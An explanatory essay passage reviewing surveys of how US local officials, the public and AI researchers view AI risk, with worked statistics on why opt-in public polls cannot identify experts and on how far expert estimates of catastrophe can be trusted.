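Local politicians have no professional reason to hope or fear that AI will be powerful. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports two surveys of elected officials from US counties, towns and townships, with 524 respondents in spring 2022 and 504 a year later. A non-profit drew the officials at random from a national list, though they could decline to answer.

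Most officials expected AI to do serious damage between 2025 and 2050, with 83% expecting more surveillance, 69% more misinformation and 53% a weaker American democracy. The 17 effects in the questionnaire didn't include extinction or loss of control, so the answers don't show how many officials expected AI to destroy society. The closest effect listed was a war between great powers, which 56% thought AI would make more likely, while 24% said they didn't know.

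Male officials were more optimistic than female officials about AI's effect on quality of life, by 0.26 points on a scale from −2 to 2. Republicans were about 0.32 points more pessimistic than Democrats. Better-educated officials were slightly less inclined to expect AI to make a great-power war more likely. Hatz and colleagues controlled for these characteristics, as well as age, race and several facts about the place each official represented. They found no significant change in expected effects between 2022 and 2023, although ChatGPT came out in between. 54% of the officials said they didn't feel well enough informed to make decisions about AI.

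The Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* found that 70% of respondents said AI already meaningfully increases the risk of biological weapons development. One commentator was surprised by this, having heard less agreement from people who build biological AI models or have worked in laboratories. If that impression is right, the people closest to a technology aren't always the most alarmed by it. Someone can also think that AI helps weapons makers without expecting it to end civilisation.

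None of these surveys gives separate results for economists or for staff at the leading AI companies. The closest group to company staff is Field's 14 industry respondents, who were the most inclined to call catastrophic risks overstated. But they could work anywhere in the industry, and there are too few of them to distinguish their average of 3.57 from the academics' 3.27.

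## Why public samples cannot show what experts think

Surveys of AI specialists are hard to organise, and most of the people invited don't reply. A large public poll can't replace them, even if we look only at respondents who say they work on AI, because specialists are so rare that false claims can easily outnumber true ones.

An online poll of 2,000 adults in a country where 0.5% of people are AI specialists should include about 10 specialists. If 2% of the other 1,990 respondents wrongly claim to be specialists, that adds about 40 false ones, so about four in five of the poll's "experts" aren't experts.

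If every real specialist says so, the share of claimants who are genuine is

p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the share of specialists in the population and f is the share of everyone else who falsely claims to be one. With p = 0.005 and f = 0.02, the answer is about 20%. The formula doesn't contain the sample size, so a bigger poll wouldn't help. Among 200,000 people there would be 1,000 real specialists and nearly 4,000 false ones.

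The false experts can badly distort the result. If one of the 10 real specialists thinks AI is likely to cause extinction, and so do 20 of the 40 others, the pollster will report that 42% of AI experts hold the belief (21 of 50), when only 10% of the real specialists in the sample do.

Even a pollster who could identify the 10 real specialists would learn very little from them. The margin of error for a 50% answer would be

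1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5/10) ≈ 0.31

or 31 points, so the true share could be anywhere from 19% to 81%. Reducing the margin to five points would take about 384 specialists, and finding that many in a random sample would take about 77,000 interviews.

Both rates in this example are illustrative, and 0.5% is probably too high. For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Pew Research Center listed everyone it could find in the United States who had presented or published at any of 21 AI conferences in 2023 or 2024. The list had 8,377 people, about one in 32,000 American adults. A random sample of 2,000 adults would include someone from that list about one time in sixteen. Many specialists never appear at such conferences, but even a hundred times as many people as Pew found would be less than 0.5% of adults.

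### False claims in online polls

The assumed 2% rate of false claims may be too low for an opt-in panel. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, describes a November 2024 survey of 11,114 American adults that included four questions to which the true answer was almost certainly no. Yet 10% said they had visited the International Space Station, 8% said they had served on a Polar-class icebreaker, though only two such ships ever existed, and 9% said they had received payments in 2023 from a railway agency that closed in 1920. In total, 18% answered yes to at least one of the four questions. If 8% of non-specialists claimed to be AI specialists, the poll of 2,000 would have 159 false experts and 10 real ones.

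Many of these respondents just want to finish surveys quickly and collect the reward. An earlier Pew Research Center study found that they tend to choose positive answers rather than answer at random. People who say yes to everything would count as believers on a question like "Is AI likely to destroy humanity?", which would make the supposed experts look more worried than the real ones are.

False claims are much more common in some groups than in others. In another opt-in survey by Pew Research Center, 12% of adults under 30 said they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. So did 24% of people who described themselves as Hispanic, but only 2% of everyone else. Mercer warns that insincere respondents often pretend to be young or Hispanic, so these figures don't mean that people who really belong to these groups are bad respondents. Insincere respondents may do this because researchers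 are keen to recruit these groups, so claiming to belong to one makes them more likely to qualify for a survey.

The four trap questions also caught more men than women (a gap of 9 points) and more graduates than people with some college education (11 points). False experts may therefore often describe themselves as young male graduates. Many real AI researchers could describe themselves the same way, so checking a claim of expertise against age, gender and education would expose few false experts.

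Pollsters can remove some of these people. Before any screening, 7% of Mercer's respondents answered yes to at least 10 of 15 unrelated yes-or-no questions, and the trap questions reduced this share to 1%. Matching names and addresses to voter records raised the share to 12%, partly because many honest people had declined to give their names. Pollsters have no direct way to know how many false respondents remain. But even if screening removed nine in ten of the 40 false experts, the poll would still have only 10 real ones.

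According to Mercer, panels that recruit people offline by random sampling are generally immune to this kind of fraud. But their members can still tick the wrong box or overrate themselves. "AI expert" is a vaguer category than "person who has been in space", so someone who is good with chatbots might sincerely claim to be one.

### Poor substitutes for expertise

Asking people whether they are experts doesn't identify every expert. In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) surveyed authors from three leading machine-learning conferences and a sample of US voters. They asked "Do you consider yourself an AI expert?", with five answers from "definitely not" to "definitely yes". Of the 118 conference authors, 107 (91%) answered probably or definitely yes. The other 11 didn't call themselves experts, although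 they had published at one of these conferences. The team doesn't report how many voters called themselves experts.

The available options also affect how people rate themselves. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) asked 119 academics who worked on AI to rate themselves on a scale that included "well-informed" just below "expert". Only 57 (48%) chose "expert" or "recognized authority", while 51 chose "well-informed". The two groups of academics may have differed in experience, but some people probably chose "well-informed" out of modesty.

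Researchers sometimes identify experts by traits they usually have, such as a degree or a technical job, but far too many other people share those traits. Of the 396 voters in Gruetzemacher's sample, 217 had at least a bachelor's degree. If 0.5% of voters are AI specialists, only about two of those graduates were specialists. Self-rated knowledge has the same problem, since 74% of the 403 Americans in the Clearer Thinking survey claimed at least moderate knowledge of AI.

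AI use once distinguished experts from the public fairly well. In 2024, 98% of the experts in Pew Research Center's survey had used a chatbot, compared with 33% of US adults. But a sample of 2,000 adults would still include about 660 users, of whom perhaps 10 would be AI specialists. By October 2025, the share of users in the Yahoo/YouGov poll was 58%, which would be 1,160 people in a sample of 2,000. Selecting people who work in computing gives a smaller group. If 5% of adults work in computing, including all the specialists, the group has 100 people, 90 of whom specialise in something else.

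These substitutes would do little harm if non-experts who share such traits thought like experts, but they may not. In the 2023 YouGov survey, frequent users of AI were much more likely than non-users to be concerned that it would end humanity. In Gruetzemacher's survey, taken in October 2023, conference authors thought such catastrophes less likely than voters did. Using frequent users as a stand-in for experts would therefore have wrongly suggested that experts were more worried than the public.

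### When researchers ask both groups the same questions

To compare the public with experts, a researcher has to recruit the experts separately and ask both groups the same questions. Three teams have done this.

| Study | Public | Experts | Question closest to AI-doom belief | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, August to October 2024 | 5,410 US adults from a probability panel | 1,013 US conference authors and presenters, out of 7,933 contacted | How likely is AI to cause major harm to humans in the next 20 years? | Extremely or very likely: 35% of the public, 20% of experts |
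| Gruetzemacher and colleagues, October 2023 | 396 US voters from an opt-in panel | 118 machine-learning authors, out of 8,000 contacted | How likely are an AI dystopia, the collapse of civilisation and extinction in the next decade or two? | Higher chances from voters |
| Brauner and colleagues, published 2025 | 1,100 people in Germany from a research panel | 119 academics, mostly in Germany, out of about 450 contacted | Will AI destroy humanity within ten years? | On a scale from −100 to 100: −19.8 from the public, −76.0 from experts |

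Pew Research Center has by far the largest expert sample, and a broad one, drawn from trade events and ethics conferences as well as technical meetings such as NeurIPS. The first invitations got very few replies, so Pew waited for the academic year to begin, rewrote the email to stress the topic's importance, and offered a $25 gift card. About 13% of those contacted eventually took part. Nobody knows the make-up of the AI expert population, so Pew couldn't weight the answers, and it says the results represent only the experts who responded.

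The experts were far more positive about AI than the public. Pew Research Center found that 56% of them expected it to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Only 15% of the experts were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 51% of the public, and 76% of the experts thought AI would benefit them personally, compared with 24% of the public.

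These differences don't extend to every subject. The experts were more likely than the public to expect AI to harm elections (61% against 50%) and slightly more likely to worry about people getting inaccurate information from AI (70% against 66%). The same share of both groups, 55%, worried about bias in AI decisions.

Pew's question about "major harm to humans" is the closest to AI doom, but respondents could have had very different harms in mind. Mass unemployment would qualify, and a flood of faked videos might too. The 15-point gap between the public and the experts therefore can't be read as a gap in belief about extinction.

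### Men and women among Pew's experts

Men were more optimistic about AI than women, and the gap was wider among the experts than among the public. Among the experts, 63% of men and 36% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 22% of men and 12% of women in the general public.

Such a large gap makes the overall expert figure depend on how many women replied. If w is the share of women, then

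63 × (1 − w) + 36 × w = 56

which gives a w of about 0.26. With equal numbers of men and women, the share of positive experts would have been about 50%. If women had made up only a tenth of the sample, it would have been about 60%. Still, none of this would close the gap with the public, because even the female experts were more positive than men in the general population.

Female experts were more likely than male experts to predict a negative effect (23% against 12%), but also more likely to predict an equal mix of good and bad (36% against 19%). These answers don't show that female experts are more likely to expect extinction. They are consistent with AI Impacts' finding that female researchers gave lower probabilities to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes.

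### Is the public more worried about extinction?

The German comparison includes a statement about AI destroying humanity. Brauner and colleagues wrote 71 short statements about what AI might do within ten years, and each person rated a random 15 of them. One six-point scale ran from "will not happen" to "will happen". The researchers converted these ratings to numbers from −100 to 100, so a score of −76 doesn't mean a 12% chance.

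The public's average of −19.8 for "destroys humanity" corresponds to the third of the six points, just on the "will not happen" side of the middle. The experts' average of −76.0 was between the first and second points. On whether humans will lose control of AI, the public leaned towards yes, with an average of 18.1, and the experts leaned towards no, with −24.2.

Each statement went to about a fifth of the participants, so about 25 experts rated the one on destroying humanity (119 × 15/71). If individual ratings varied as much as they did across the whole survey, where the team reports a standard deviation of about 67, the margin of error on the difference between the groups is roughly 28 points. The difference is 56 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Recruitment is a bigger worry, because the team found the experts through its own contacts and published email addresses, and asked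 them to forward the invitation to colleagues.

The experts also rated the destruction of humanity more negatively than the public did, at −80.8 on average compared with −43.4. Brauner and colleagues write in their results that the public felt more negatively about it, but their table shows the opposite.

The public's average rating of −43.4 is strange, since one would expect nearly everybody to give the end of humanity the lowest possible rating. Some people may have answered carelessly or stayed near the middle of every scale, in which case their likelihood ratings were probably too close to the middle as well. If attentive members of the public disliked the idea as much as the experts did, and the rest averaged zero on both questions, about 46% of the public would have answered carelessly, and the attentive people's average likelihood rating would have been about −37. The gap with the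 experts would shrink from 56 points to 39. That probably overcorrects, because the team had already removed people who failed an attention check.

When Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked for percentages, voters gave higher chances than conference authors did to the three catastrophes in the survey (an AI dystopia, the collapse of civilisation and human extinction). The difference was 0.656 in the study's statistical model. If this is on the log-odds scale, as is usual for such models, then when a typical author said 10%, a similar voter would say about 18%. Both groups considered these catastrophes less likely than economic or ethical problems.

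This estimate is also rough. After weighting, the sample of 396 voters is only about as precise as a random sample of 141. The email to researchers had "Societal-Scale AI Risks" in its subject line, so people with strong views may have been especially likely to reply. AI Impacts' invitations didn't mention risk. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they can't tell whether experts are complacent about a technology they help to build or voters are alarmist.

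There is therefore good evidence that the public is more negative than experts about AI's general impact. For extinction, the evidence depends on 118 authors in one study and about 25 academics in the other. Comparisons between separate surveys are inconsistent. The people Rethink Priorities surveyed gave a higher median estimate than the researchers AI Impacts surveyed (15% against 5%), but the graduates surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a slightly lower one than its AI specialists (2% against 3%).

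*Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) found no significant relation between how positively members of the German public rated the 71 developments and how likely they thought them. Perceived risks and benefits explained 96% of the differences in how positive the ratings were.

### Reading public opinion from experts

The opposite mistake is to assume that the public thinks what experts think. In Pew Research Center's surveys, the shares of experts and of the American public who expect AI to be good for the country differed by 39 points. Experts don't seem to know the public especially well either. Among the experts, 79% said that people in the United States interact with AI several times a day or more, but only 27% of the public said that they did so themselves. The experts may be right, since people often use AI, such as a spam filter,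 without noticing it. But people who don't know they are using AI won't base their opinion of it on that experience.

Prominent individuals are an even worse guide to what the public or other experts think. Reporters quote people who say striking things, so a researcher who resigns because he fears for humanity makes the news, while one who puts the risk at 2% and stays in his job doesn't. Open letters are also hard to interpret. Three hundred signatories could be most of a small field or 1% of a large one, and researchers who didn't sign may have disagreed with the letter or never seen it.

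Well-known experts can still influence what the public believes. Brauner and colleagues cite Neri and Cozman, who argue that experts' public statements can make people more aware of some dangers, including existential ones. This influence may explain why some of the public's beliefs resemble those of famous researchers, but it doesn't make either group's views representative of the other's.

### From expert opinion to the truth

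Even if a perfect survey found that the median AI researcher puts the chance of catastrophe at 5%, that alone would not show that the chance is 5%.

There is a good case for that step. Researchers know more than other people about how AI systems work and where they fail, and they are likely to notice early if the systems become harder to control. In some fields experts clearly judge risks better than other people do. Brauner and colleagues mention aviation, where experts usually have a more accurate idea of which risks are greater. Specialists also predicted results on recent tests of AI ability more accurately than superforecasters did.

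But aviation has a long record of accidents to learn from, and there is no such record for human extinction. Even waiting until 2100 wouldn't provide much of a test of these estimates. If the true risk is 5%, humanity has a 95% chance of surviving, and if it is 40%, a 60% chance. Survival would therefore favour the lower estimate by a factor of only about 1.6 (0.95/0.60).

Experts' general record as forecasters is not very reassuring either. Brauner and colleagues, citing Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter, say that experts' predictions tend to be only slightly more accurate than the public's. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, short-term accuracy didn't show whose extinction forecasts to believe.

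Much of the question also lies outside AI researchers' field. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that AI becomes powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, a 40% chance that its developers then fail to control it, and a 25% chance that nobody else stops it in time. Her P(doom) is 5% (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25). Raising only the last number to 75% would make it 15%. Experience of training neural networks helps in estimating the first two numbers, but the third depends on how governments, companies and armies behave.

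Averaging the answers of many experts removes only the errors they don't share. If 1,000 researchers each make an independent error of around 20 points, their average will be off by about 0.6 points (20/√1,000). But if a shared influence, such as having read the same unconvincing papers or having an interest in thinking their work is safe, shifts every answer by 10 points, the average will be off by about 10 points however many reply.

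These objections don't make a layperson's guess any better, since laypeople have no record of predicting extinctions either and know less about AI. It seems reasonable to give experts' estimates more weight than one's own first impression, but much less than an engineer's estimate of the risk of a plane crash. Experts also disagree so widely that anyone who wants to defer to them has to choose which ones to believe.

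Even an accurate estimate of the risk wouldn't show what to do about it. Two people can agree that the chance of catastrophe is 5% and disagree about whether the benefits of AI are worth that risk, and a researcher's technical knowledge gives her no special authority on that question. People with very different expectations can also want similar policies. In Pew Research Center's survey, the public was much more negative about AI than the experts were, but about 60% of the public and 56% of the experts worried more about too little government regulation of AI than too much.
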